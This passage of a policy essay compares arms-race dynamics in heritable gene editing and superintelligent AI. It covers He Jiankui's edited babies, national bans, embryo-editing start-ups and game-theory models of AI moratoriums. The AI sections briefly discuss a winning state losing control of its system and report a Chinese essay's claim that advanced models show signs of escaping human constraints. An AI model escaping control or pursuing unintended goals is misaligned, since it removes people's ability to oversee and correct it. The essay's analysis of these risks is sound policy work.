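Shulman and Bostrom describe human ability as an important cause of economic success and a major input to scientific progress, which is why a government might care about it. In his book *Superintelligence*, published the same year, Bostrom expected some countries to ban genetic enhancement at first. He thought those countries would have strong incentives to follow once others showed results, because they would otherwise risk becoming "cognitive backwaters".

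Bostrom may well be right, but like Waltz he describes countries that follow others after seeing results. Metzl's claim that rivals would start immediately is much stronger, and a government that accepted only Bostrom's claim could reasonably wait. Visscher and colleagues also think that countries might feel pressure to allow editing for traits other than disease, for fear of being outcompeted. They cite a survey in which 64 per cent of Indian respondents favoured heritable editing for intelligence, far more than in any other country surveyed.

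Americans who worry about a genetic race now mostly worry about China. In *The AI Genetics Revolution Is Coming* (The New Atlantis, 2025), Bill Drexel argues that AI will help scientists read and rewrite genomes, and that China has both the data and the willingness to use it. He points to the goal in the Chinese government's 2021 five-year plan to "improve the quality of the birth population", and to a project at BGI, a large Chinese genomics company, that looked for the genetic basis of IQ. He also describes a 2019 experiment in which Chinese scientists put a human gene linked to brain development into monkeys. Six of the eleven monkeys died or had to be destroyed, and the scientists reported that the survivors performed better on cognitive tests.

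This is evidence of Chinese interest in genetic enhancement, and China's history of coercive birth control makes it more worrying than it would be elsewhere. But a policy on the "quality" of births can also mean preventing birth defects, and Drexel does not show that China has a programme to make its children cleverer. China also imprisoned He Jiankui, the scientist who made the first gene-edited babies. Drexel suggests an international declaration of principles and does not propose that the United States enhance its population.

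Parents may start competing before governments do. The Live Science article warns of a "genetic arms race" within American society, in which families who can afford embryo selection add a biological advantage to the advantages they already have. Parents can hope to see results within a few years, whereas a government would have to wait decades.

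## The first gene-edited babies and how governments responded

Metzl predicted that once one country began enhancing its people genetically, others would immediately try to keep up. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist at a university in Shenzhen, China, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. A third edited child was born in 2019. The Chinese government put He in prison, and eight years after the twins' birth, no government has announced a programme of its own.

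### What He did

He edited CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV usually needs to enter a cell. A small number of people inherit two broken copies of this gene and resist most strains of the virus. He recruited couples in which the father had HIV and tried to give their children the same resistance.

The children did not need the edit, because clinics can wash a man's sperm to keep HIV from reaching the embryo, and He's team did this too. The edits created new changes that nobody had studied in a person, rather than reproducing the natural mutation. One twin seems to have kept a working copy of the gene, so she probably gained little or no protection. People without CCR5 are more likely to become seriously ill from West Nile virus. The girls therefore ran the risks of an immature technique, including accidental changes elsewhere in their DNA, for almost no benefit, and they may pass those changes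 on to their own children.

Zou, Li and Tao (2025), in *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*, recount that the organisers of a 2015 international summit, who included members of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, already wanted no heritable editing until researchers had resolved the safety problems and there was broad consensus in its favour. He Jiankui made his announcement on the eve of the second summit, in Hong Kong, whose organisers called the risks too great for clinical trials. A few months later, a group including Feng Zhang and Emmanuelle Charpentier, two of the scientists who developed CRISPR, called for a worldwide moratorium on heritable editing.

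### China's response

The website of the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, praised the births as a Chinese milestone, then deleted the article. Within days the government ordered He to stop. Provincial investigators found that he had forged an ethics approval, and in December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison.

The court convicted him of practising medicine without a licence because China had no law that better fitted what he had done. Its ban on heritable editing came from 2003 guidelines that carried no criminal penalty. *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* points out that India, Ireland and Japan also relied on guidelines, which are harder to enforce than laws.

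China then changed its laws. In May 2020 it added an article to its Civil Code on research with human genes and embryos, and that December it made implanting an edited embryo a crime, with up to seven years in prison for the worst cases. Zou and colleagues add that China's main public research fund does not pay for heritable editing.

In July 2024 a committee of China's national science ethics body issued a guideline under which any clinical research on heritable editing is currently "irresponsible and not allowed". Such research could be considered once it is safe and effective and has broad public support. Zou and colleagues see this as a friendlier tone towards innovation than in earlier policies. The International Society for Stem Cell Research, a scientific body based in the United States, made a similar change in 2021, when it moved heritable editing from its "prohibited" category to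 "currently not permitted". To start a programme, the Chinese government would have to reverse its criminal law, but it has kept the option of doing so later.

China had reasons to punish He that had little to do with a genetic race. In 2015 Huang Junjiu's team at Sun Yat-sen University had become the first to edit human embryos, using embryos that could not have developed into babies. Many Western scientists condemned even that, and China gained a reputation for lax rules. Some critics called He's work "ethical dumping", the practice of taking experiments to countries with weaker ethical rules. A government that wanted recognition as a leading scientific power had a lot to gain from showing disapproval. Sagan's norms model, in which states build or refuse a weapon because of what it would symbolise, fits this decision better than the security model.

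### What other countries did

*Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues, 2020) surveyed the policies of 106 countries. It found that 75 prohibited heritable editing, though five of these allowed exceptions, and that no country explicitly permitted it. The other 31 had no clear position or no relevant policy.

The survey is good evidence that few governments wanted edited citizens, but much weaker evidence of how they reacted to He, because many of the bans were decades old. Germany's dates from 1990, and according to The Regulatory Review's *Editing the Human Genome* (2024), most European Union members have ratified the Oviedo Convention, a 1997 treaty that forbids changes to the genes of a person's descendants. The survey also counts policies as written. Darnovsky, Hasson and Krahn explained in a reply to a critic, *Response to Levrier re* (2021), that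 they had not tried to predict how courts or parliaments might change those policies.

Darnovsky runs the Center for Genetics and Society, which gave evidence for strict controls at the 2008 congressional hearing. In the center's *New research shows that heritable genome editing is prohibited in most countries*, she argued that, with so many bans in place, "a global agreement could be within reach". There is still no such agreement, and any country can change its own law. But most of the governments that Metzl expected to race had forbidden their scientists to take part by the time of He's announcement, and they kept those bans afterwards.

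Russia came closest to producing an imitator. In 2019 the Moscow geneticist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to edit embryos, and he later proposed helping deaf couples have hearing children. Rebrikov thought parents should decide. According to Zou and colleagues, he never obtained official approval. If the Russian government had seen He's experiment as the start of a race, it could have approved his proposal.

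Countries came closer to keeping pace with one another in laboratory research. Huang's 2015 experiment shocked many Western researchers, but within five years scientists had published more than ten papers on editing human embryos, including work in Britain and the United States. Eleven countries in the 2020 survey explicitly allowed such research as long as nobody started a pregnancy, and 23 prohibited it. The researchers published their methods, so a country that did none of this work could still learn from it. The researchers' governments contributed mainly by permitting the work, and the American government refused to fund it because federal law bars spending on research that destroys human embryos.

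### South Africa's guidelines

For a few months in 2024, South Africa looked like the first country to allow heritable gene editing. New national research ethics guidelines, issued that May, included a section on it that discussed the prospective parents and the children who might result. In October, the Center for Genetics and Society's *South Africa amended its research guidelines* argued that the country seemed to have become the first to permit the practice explicitly.

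The legal dispute concerned section 57 of the National Health Act of 2003, which forbids manipulating the genetic material of embryos "for the purpose of the reproductive cloning of a human being". If that phrase qualifies the whole sentence, the law bans only cloning, and editing an embryo to prevent a disease could be legal. Progress Educational Trust's *South Africa may allow heritable human genome editing* quotes the legal scholar Bonginkosi Shozi as saying that the guidelines merely recognised "the legal reality in South Africa". Critics answered that the law was far from clear.

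Daily Maverick's *Ethics changes notwithstanding, creating genetically modified babies is still illegal in SA* (2024) reports that the council that wrote the guidelines soon denied that it had legalised anything. The council discussed the criticism at a meeting in December 2024 and then withdrew the section. Medical Brief's *Heritable human genome editing withdrawn from ethics guidelines* reports that a short note now replaces it, saying that the country needs more consultation. Consultation was still going on in November 2026, when a national dialogue in Pretoria considered whether heritable editing could ever be acceptable.

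The permissive reading had come mostly from a few academics. In a 2023 article, one of them, the law professor Donrich Thaldar, called the update a "golden opportunity" to legislate, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *South Africa Does Not Allow Heritable Human Genome Editing*. He and his allies based their arguments on the interests of parents and children. South Africa's government did not claim that it needed gene-edited citizens because China had them. Nor did other countries loosen their rules when South Africa appeared to have done so.

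In May 2025 the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, which represents companies as well as researchers, called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing. Their members mostly develop treatments for people who are already sick. They have a commercial reason to avoid heritable editing, because a scandal over edited babies could bring new restrictions on the whole field. The moratorium would not be binding, but the call for it shows that much of the industry does not want to join a race to develop heritable editing.

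### Companies look for permissive countries

According to Undark (2026), reporting in 2025 identified three start-ups that want to develop embryo editing and possibly use it in pregnancies: Bootstrap Bio, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics.

Manhattan Genomics first called itself Manhattan Project. Its co-founder Cathy Tie told NPR (2025) that the founders chose the name deliberately, because they thought their mission to end genetic disease was as significant as the original project. The wartime project was secret, but Tie announced hers on the radio and said she wanted to work "in the light".

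American law prohibits the companies from starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Since 2015 Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering any trial that would do so, and such a trial is illegal without the agency's permission. Some observers told NPR that this might change under President Trump, who favours deregulation and has supported IVF. The ban was still in place in September 2026, when *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) described Tie's case for reconsidering it.

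Companies have therefore looked abroad. Preventive has considered the United Arab Emirates, where the rules may be more flexible, according to Viterbi Conversations in Ethics' *Build-A-Baby*. Preventive's founder, Lucas Harrington, says the company is still doing only preclinical research. Bootstrap Bio's founder wrote in 2024 that a venture capitalist had flown him to Honduras, according to WIRED's *Designer Baby Companies Are in Turmoil*. In Próspera, a special economic zone in Honduras, another company has already sold an experimental gene therapy under light regulation.

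Three-person IVF, a less drastic fertility technique, shows how easily this could work. It combines the parents' DNA with an egg from a donor so that a mother does not pass on defects in her mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. Britain licenses it for that purpose, and the United States prohibits it. The Center for Genetics and Society, citing an investigation by the news site STAT, reports that clinics in countries without regulation now routinely offer it to foreign patients. A country that hosts such clinics earns money from them, even if it has no interest in genetically improving its own population. These companies are looking for something much closer to Metzl's imaginary Central Asian state, which sells enhancement to foreign parents, than to his imaginary Chinese programme.

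So far the companies have not achieved much. Bootstrap Bio has closed. Manhattan Genomics shut down in March 2026 after what Tie called a "co-founder conflict", and she immediately started another New York company, Origin Genomics, which is testing its methods on cells. He Jiankui is out of prison and wants to resume work on gene-edited babies, according to Stein (2025). Greely, Metzl's critic, is more worried about this kind of haste, and told Stein that moving fast and breaking things is a bad approach to reproduction because "the things you are breaking are babies".

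The science has moved faster than the companies. In June 2026 Egli's team at Columbia University reported the embryo edits that Metzl mentions. The team used base editing, which changes a single letter of DNA without cutting through both strands. According to Reason, when Egli's laboratory used ordinary CRISPR in 2020 to try to correct a mutation that causes blindness, the correction worked only about half the time. The other embryos lost long stretches of DNA or a whole chromosome.

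The new experiments targeted PCSK9, a gene that affects cholesterol, and the HBG genes, which control a form of haemoglobin that could compensate for sickle cell disease. The edits avoided the earlier kind of damage, but many embryos were mosaics, with the change in only some cells. This is a serious problem for clinics because testing a few cells can't show what the rest of the embryo contains. Egli said the method was not ready for clinics.

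One of the co-authors, Nathan Treff, works for Nucleus Genomics, a company that sells embryo testing. *Optimized Offspring* (D'Agostino, 2026) also describes private investment in the field. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has backed Preventive, and Peter Thiel's investment firm has funded embryo screening. These investors may be racing one another for customers or to be first, but they aren't competing on behalf of a state.

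### A death in a Chinese trial

China has regulated somatic editing much more loosely than embryo editing. Doctors at major hospitals can test some new treatments once their own hospital has approved the trial, without asking the national drug regulator. The number of these trials grew elevenfold between 2015 and 2023, to more than a thousand, according to The Straits Times' *Patient death in China gene editing trial draws fire* (2026). The trials have helped Chinese companies develop treatments quickly and license them to Western drugmakers.

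In March 2025 a six-year-old girl died in a gene-editing trial at Xinhua Hospital in Shanghai. She had a severe immune reaction and died a few days after doctors tried to use base editing to correct a mutation that affected her brain development. CBS News' *6-year-old girl dies in gene-editing trial, leading to scientist's firing* (2026) reports that her condition had not been life-threatening. Her parents had contributed $860,000 to the research and her treatment. The hospital paid a fine of about $3,600.

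The public learned of the death only in July 2026, from an investigation by *Science* and Retraction Watch. The researchers had left it out of a paper on the therapy published that February. In November a Shanghai task force found that they had also failed to flag warning signs in monkeys, and that the hospital's ethics committee had approved the trial without enough evidence of safety. The authorities fired the two lead researchers and barred them from government science projects for five years, according to The Straits Times' *China fires researchers after child dies in gene-editing trial* (2026). Two more deaths became public, both in Chinese trials of other companies' therapies.

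China had already begun to tighten the rules. Regulations that took effect in May 2026 confine such trials to leading hospitals, set stricter manufacturing standards, increase penalties and forbid hospitals from charging patients to take part in research. But they also let qualified hospitals sell some advanced treatments without registering them as drugs. The Chinese government seems to want both a fast-growing industry and fewer scandals, and to be still deciding how to balance the two.

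In August 2026 two members of Congress cited the three deaths to urge the FDA to examine Chinese trial data more closely. They treated China's looser rules as a reason to distrust its results. American officials could instead have cited the speed of Chinese trials as a reason to loosen their own rules. Commercial competition with China is a common argument in Washington for faster trials of ordinary medicines.

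The argument from foreign competition does appear in debates about genome editing generally. Zou and colleagues cite Michael Morrison, a researcher at Oxford, who warns that overly strict rules could hold back a country's biotechnology industry and so its competitiveness. His warning is about companies and exports, and a country can respond to it by approving more treatments for sick people. The founders of the embryo-editing companies have mostly argued for preventing genetic disease instead. Metzl, whose articles did much to popularise the idea of a genetic race, said in NewsNation's *Genetically engineered babies* that trying to edit embryos for pregnancies now would be "Nuremberg style human experimentation".

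### Whether 2018 was a fair test

Metzl could reply that He Jiankui's experiment barely tested his prediction. Metzl was writing about a country that produced more capable people, whereas He Jiankui had tried to protect three children from HIV, which they were unlikely to catch from their parents. Even if the edit had worked perfectly, a country full of such children would have had fewer infections but no stronger an army or economy, so its rivals would have had no need to keep pace. The Chinese government had also disowned the work, so other governments had no reason to see it as the start of a national programme.

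This objection is mostly right. One possible exception is the speculation in the press in 2019 that He Jiankui had accidentally made the twins cleverer, since mice without the CCR5 gene do better on some tests of memory. No one has shown such an effect in the twins, and He said in Hong Kong that he opposed using gene editing for enhancement. A nervous government could still have used the speculation as an excuse to start its own research on cleverer children, but there is no sign that any did.

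He Jiankui's experiment supports Greely's point that cheating would be easy. He created the pregnancies with a small team and ordinary fertility equipment, and the world found out only after the twins were born. Other governments could not be sure that China had no more edited children, but they kept their bans anyway. This was probably because they didn't think a few secretly edited children could hurt them, which would make a ban about as safe for a country whether or not others kept theirs.

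The objection also weakens Metzl's prediction, because countries that wait for proof of a national advantage will not start as soon as a rival does.

A harder test may come from an edit like the one to PCSK9. Some people inherit a version of this gene that does not work, and they have low cholesterol and far fewer heart attacks. Almost anyone could benefit from that, not just families with a rare disease. If one country made the edit safe and legal, parents elsewhere would probably ask for it or travel to get it, and patients and clinics would put pressure on their governments long before the armed forces took an interest.

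## Superintelligent AI

In 1993 the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge told a NASA-sponsored symposium that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. His paper *The Coming Technological Singularity* argued that this would happen even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it. Advances in automation bring such large economic and military advantages, he wrote, that forbidding them only ensures "that someone else will get them first".

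Vinge was making a prediction, and he didn't advise any country to build superintelligent AI first. He also thought it could cause human extinction, which a country couldn't escape by winning the race. That advice came in November 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI, but the commission's report offered little evidence of a Chinese state programme to build it. Frisch and Peierls had no evidence of a German bomb project either, though Britain was already at war when they wrote.

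The premise that superintelligence would be decisive came from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that it would give a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". Katzke and Futerman noted at the end of that year that most people in Washington still wanted a general technological lead over China, not superintelligence specifically. A government can pursue that lead without racing to superintelligence.

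### American and Chinese positions in late 2026

The US government now blurs this distinction by using "super intelligence" (SI) to mean AI in general. *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (Stan, 2026) reports that President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that American documents would call AI "super intelligence". The White House lists "Lead the World in SI" first among its top priorities, but given this usage, the slogan is not a plan to build a system far beyond human ability.

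Trump does use the matching argument, however. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up. The next day Trump said he worried about losing the American lead over China and that winning would help to deal with the risks (AsiaOne, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins" and that critics were raising "things that won't happen". He therefore thinks AI is decisive and poses little danger to its owner, the combination that most favours racing.

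Trump's government has also negotiated with China. At a summit that month, he and President Xi Jinping agreed to create a channel for discussing AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Before they met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would keep competing but share testing methods and alert each other directly to serious AI incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

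In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules on AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, 2026). Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on "joint guardrails". Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). None of these commitments limits how capable a system either country may build. New American restrictions on AI chips were straining relations at the same time (CNA, *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026).

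Xi told a conference in July that AI should be a fine horse that runs both fast and steadily, according to the state news agency Xinhua (2026). On 16 November the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi* (2026), published an essay that went much further. It said that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, systems might develop goals that people did not intend and even threaten human survival.

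Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). But the essay doesn't call for slowing down, and it may express the journal's view more than a change of policy. It also blames unnamed countries, clearly including the United States, for repeated export controls, and proposes starting cooperation with less sensitive subjects such as weather warnings and disaster relief.

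Chinese companies are competing. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu, a leading developer, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. These plans are evidence that a rival is able and willing to try to build superintelligence, but they don't show that the Chinese government would reject a limit on it if the United States accepted the same one.

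### Why winning might be worse than nobody building

Advocates of a race to superintelligence assume that it would be decisive and that governments know this. Katzke and Futerman argue that if both assumptions are true, the race is too dangerous to enter.

To defeat a nuclear power, a superintelligent system would have to stop that country from retaliating with nuclear weapons, so China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their survival. They might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, in the hope of keeping the war limited. The United States could avoid this risk if its rivals didn't grasp what superintelligence could do, but the case for racing depends on the assumption that they do. It could try to keep the project secret, but the project's size would make that very hard. Its rivals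 might also hold back because they expected to win the race, but then the United States could not count on winning it.

A country that won the race to superintelligence could still lose control of its system. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely this is, but they point out that a machine able to overpower a rival's armed forces could also overpower its owner's. They also think superintelligence would be hardest to control after the sudden leap in ability needed to make it decisive. If the United States won and kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have so much power at home that American democracy might not survive.

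If these dangers are large enough, a government would rather nobody built superintelligence than be the only one to build it. The race is then a trust dilemma, like game B in the worked example.

This is a good reply to anyone who sees superintelligence as a more extreme version of the atomic bomb. It is less effective against an official who expects to control the system and thinks that China would protest rather than attack. Researchers disagree widely about how likely such an attack is. The reply also barely applies to those who only want a general lead in AI, as Katzke and Futerman acknowledge.

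### A model of a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quantifies this disagreement in a model where two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each choose once whether to race or to pause. A winner that raced has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its system, which is a catastrophe for both states, while a winner that paused has no such risk.

Winning safely is worth 1. Losing to a rival that keeps control is worth 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage, so with W = 1 the loser gets nothing. A catastrophe is worth −C. The model also includes the gap in ability between the states and a measure of technological uncertainty, σ. Ability and speed largely decide who wins when σ is low, but luck matters more as σ rises.

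Take two equal states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. If both pause, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning, worth 0.5. A state that races against a paused rival raises its chance of winning to 82 per cent, which is worth

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C).

This is less than 0.5 once C exceeds about 1.6. So if a rival pauses, pausing too is the better choice when a catastrophe would be more than about 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good.

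Pausing while the rival races is much harder to justify. The paused state's chance of winning falls to 18 per cent, but the chance of catastrophe falls only from 15 per cent to about 12 per cent, because the rival will probably win and may lose control of its own system. Pausing is then worthwhile only if C exceeds about 8.9. The table gives the corresponding values of C for equal states under other assumptions, calculated from the paper's formulas.

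| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | Both race | Depends on trust | Pause, whatever the rival does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | C below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | above 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | C below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | above 2.2 |

A moratorium is therefore easier to reach when the loser keeps more and nobody can be sure that racing will work. A large lead, however, can give the two sides different incentives. Suppose the frontrunner would win 88 per cent of the time if both raced or both paused, with W and σ as in the top row. When C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the frontrunner does best to pause, but the laggard does best to race because racing is its only real chance of winning.

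Whether a government races to build superintelligent AI depends on how much worse it thinks extinction would be than domination by a rival. A government that thinks Chinese or American domination would be about as bad as extinction will race, while one that thinks extinction would be ten times worse will usually pause. Roussel and colleagues think governments' estimates of the danger are rising. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in England, and President Biden's order on AI safety that year. But Trump revoked that order in January 2025 and now dismisses the warnings.

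The model's assumptions also favor moratoriums. If both states pause, one of them still eventually gets superintelligence, without any risk. A real pause might last for decades or fail to make the technology safe. The model also leaves out cheating, and the paper concedes that poor verification could defeat a moratorium that both sides wanted. Two of the paper's seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, although readers can check the algebra themselves.

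Other models give more support to racing. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), Lisa Abraham and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, model a race in which states earn returns before anyone reaches AGI. In an earlier model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, knowing more about a rival's progress can make a race more dangerous, because teams that know the race is close take fewer safety precautions. Inspections that reveal each side's progress could therefore do harm unless they also stop the race.

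### An experiment on falling behind

These models assume that governments calculate which choice serves them best. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a race. Pairs of participants played a game that lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more immediately. Each Unsafe choice also increased the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. This risk reached 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group, for a player who always chose Unsafe.

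Contrary to the researchers' predictions, people did not play more safely when the maximum risk was higher, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. Players facing a 90 per cent risk chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60 per cent.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that people copied their opponents. In the main comparison, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just done so. The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead cut the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this was only just statistically significant in one analysis and not in another. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, being ahead didn't reduce the odds.

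A game like this can show that ordinary people sometimes respond more to a competitor than to the size of a risk. That casts doubt on the hope that governments will stop racing once they see how great the danger is. But the players risked only a setback to themselves, whereas a government that lost control of a superintelligent system would endanger everyone, including itself. Governments also have advisers, months to think and ways of talking to each other. The experiment is a reason to check whether states copy their rivals, but the history of the hydrogen bomb and of Soviet biological weapons is better evidence that they do.

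### The case for racing

Much of what governments want from AI doesn't require superintelligence. Less capable systems could speed up research, write software or find weaknesses in an enemy's computers. Zhou Li (2026), in a Chinese commentary on AI and global governance, mentions foreign reports that American forces used generative AI to select targets in Iran. Companies build such systems with the same methods that might one day produce superintelligence, so a country that stopped developing advanced AI would give up benefits it was fairly sure to get. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative research group, argued in 2025 that a unilateral ban on superintelligence would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

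A narrower limit would let a country keep today's AI while not building much larger or self-improving systems. Similarly, the American advisers who opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949 wanted to keep improving atomic bombs. But such a limit is harder to define for AI, because nobody knows exactly which system would be the first dangerous one.

Advocates of racing also fear that a less careful country would win. Suppose that a careful developer has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins, a careless one has a 30 per cent chance, and the careful one wins 80 per cent of the time. If both race, the overall risk is

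0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 14 per cent.

If the careful developer drops out, the risk rises to 30 per cent. This is a strong argument against stopping alone, probably the best one available to a company or government that takes the danger seriously, but it does not apply if both developers stop. It also depends on the careless developer staying careless without a rival, and each side tends to think it is the careful one.

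Amodei has argued both for gaining an advantage over rivals and for coordinating with them. In 2024 he wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". *AIpocalypse Now* (Ferguson, 2026) reports that by September 2026 he was calling for slower progress, common safety standards among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible". Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the organisation AI Safety Connect, also supported coordination. He told the Chinese news site The Paper (2026) that if one side refuses all constraints, other countries will have little reason to slow down alone, so the United States and China must first agree on what not to do.

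*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes how companies and politicians also invoke the race with China to oppose ordinary safety rules. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which supporters said the country needed to beat China, but it did not become law. Abiri argues that a lead in AI doesn't last long enough to justify giving up safety rules. By one measure, the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months.

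Because countries can copy each other's advances quickly, one that waits doesn't lose much, at least with today's AI. That would no longer be true if AI systems took over the work of improving AI, because a small lead might then grow too fast for anyone to close. Whether this will happen is probably the most important factual question in the dispute, and neither government can answer it by watching the other.

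### How a leading country could reassure its rivals

A country that expects to build superintelligent AI first could try to convince others that it won't use its advantage to destroy them. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States might do this. They want to make its rivals less afraid of what it would do with powerful AI, and so less likely to launch a preventive attack. They don't ask the United States to stop developing AI.

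The simplest approach is for a government to promise publicly to respect other countries' sovereignty, so that breaking its word would damage its reputation. It could also take steps that make attacking them difficult or impossible, which Patell and Guest call foreclosure guarantees. Their practical suggestions include writing respect for sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave, using hardware that prevents models from acquiring certain capabilities, and changing the laws on war powers. They consider some other ideas speculative, such as systems that automatically become less capable over time.

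Promises of this kind are hard to trust for two reasons. Breaking one would damage a country's reputation, but that might not matter to a country that could dominate all the others and no longer needed their cooperation. An aggressive government would therefore make the same promise as a peaceful one and break it later. Governments also change, so even if Chinese officials trusted the current US president, they could not know who would control the system in five years, or how such power would affect that person's intentions.

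Patell and Guest conclude that fully reassuring rivals would be very hard if everyone were certain that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage. They are more hopeful about the real situation, in which rivals doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, or that it would use it to destroy them. A little more confidence might then be enough to prevent a war. But the Soviet Union did not believe that Nixon had given up biological weapons, even though he had.

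### How AI differs from a bomb

Private companies build the most capable AI systems and sell them to hundreds of millions of people, whereas the physicists of the Manhattan Project worked for a government on a device with one purpose. These systems may still alarm foreign governments. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated AlphaGo, a Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind, as evidence of American state power. The American government has since given such suspicions some basis by awarding military AI contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

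Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025), in a Chinese journal of international politics, warn against two mistakes in comparing AI with nuclear weapons. One is to assume that because both are revolutionary they must work alike. The other is to treat the rivalry between the United States and China as a second Cold War and overlook everyone else. Open-weight models support both points because anyone can download and run them, whereas no government has ever released a working nuclear weapon for others to copy. According to Zhou, three leading Chinese companies, Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Zhipu, have released their best models with open weights. The American company Meta released an open-weight model in August 2026.

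Yet AI, like nuclear weapons, needs enormous industrial sites. Zhou cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that data centres will use 565 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2026, up from 447 in 2025. One site in Finland, which is not among the largest, is designed to draw 75 megawatts and hold 60,000 AI chips. Satellites can photograph such sites, electricity companies have to supply them, and only a few firms make the chips. An inspector looking for a secret superintelligence project would therefore have much more evidence to work with than one looking for a Soviet anthrax laboratory.

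It is harder to find out what the chips are being used for. A company can use the same building to answer customers' questions one week and train a new model the next. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI, but this seems too optimistic if a commercial developer could reach superintelligence by improving its ordinary products. Developers also keep finding ways to do more with fewer chips, so a limit on the number of chips would have to tighten over time. And AI has no equivalent of the test explosion that Fermi and Rabi relied on, because a company could train and test a dangerous system without anyone outside the building noticing.

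## Whether gene editing resembles a single secret superweapon

The argument that governments must match their rivals' technology developed around the atomic bomb, which one government could build in secret and use as soon as it worked. Gene editing is a set of techniques that thousands of laboratories and hospitals already use, mostly on cells, crops and sick people. Rivals would have reason to fear it only if a state used it to make its soldiers or population more capable. The table judges gene editing by that use and counts medicine as part of its civilian value.

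| | Atomic and hydrogen bombs | Biological weapons | Gene editing | Superintelligent AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How decisive | Very, for a sole owner with enough bombs | Not very, against a nuclear power | Not at all for decades | Possibly completely, but disputed |
| Time before it pays off | A few years | Several years | About 20 years for one child, longer for a workforce | Unknown, though ordinary AI pays already |
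| Can a state hide it? | Factories and large tests are hard to hide | Yes, for almost two decades in the Soviet case | A few pregnancies, yes; a national programme, probably not | Computing sites, no; what the chips are doing, often yes |
| Who develops it | Governments | Governments, sometimes behind civilian fronts | Universities, hospitals and companies | Mostly private companies |
| Civilian value | Nuclear power, from related technology | Vaccines and drugs, from related technology | Treatments for disease | Very large |
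| Late-mover cost | High against a hostile monopoly, but a few months in York's worst case for the hydrogen bomb | Low for the United States | Low, if the country keeps a good biotechnology industry | Low today, but very high if AI takes over AI research |
| Can others verify abstention? | Partly, through materials and tests | Barely | Barely in a single clinic, better across a country | Partly, through computing sites |

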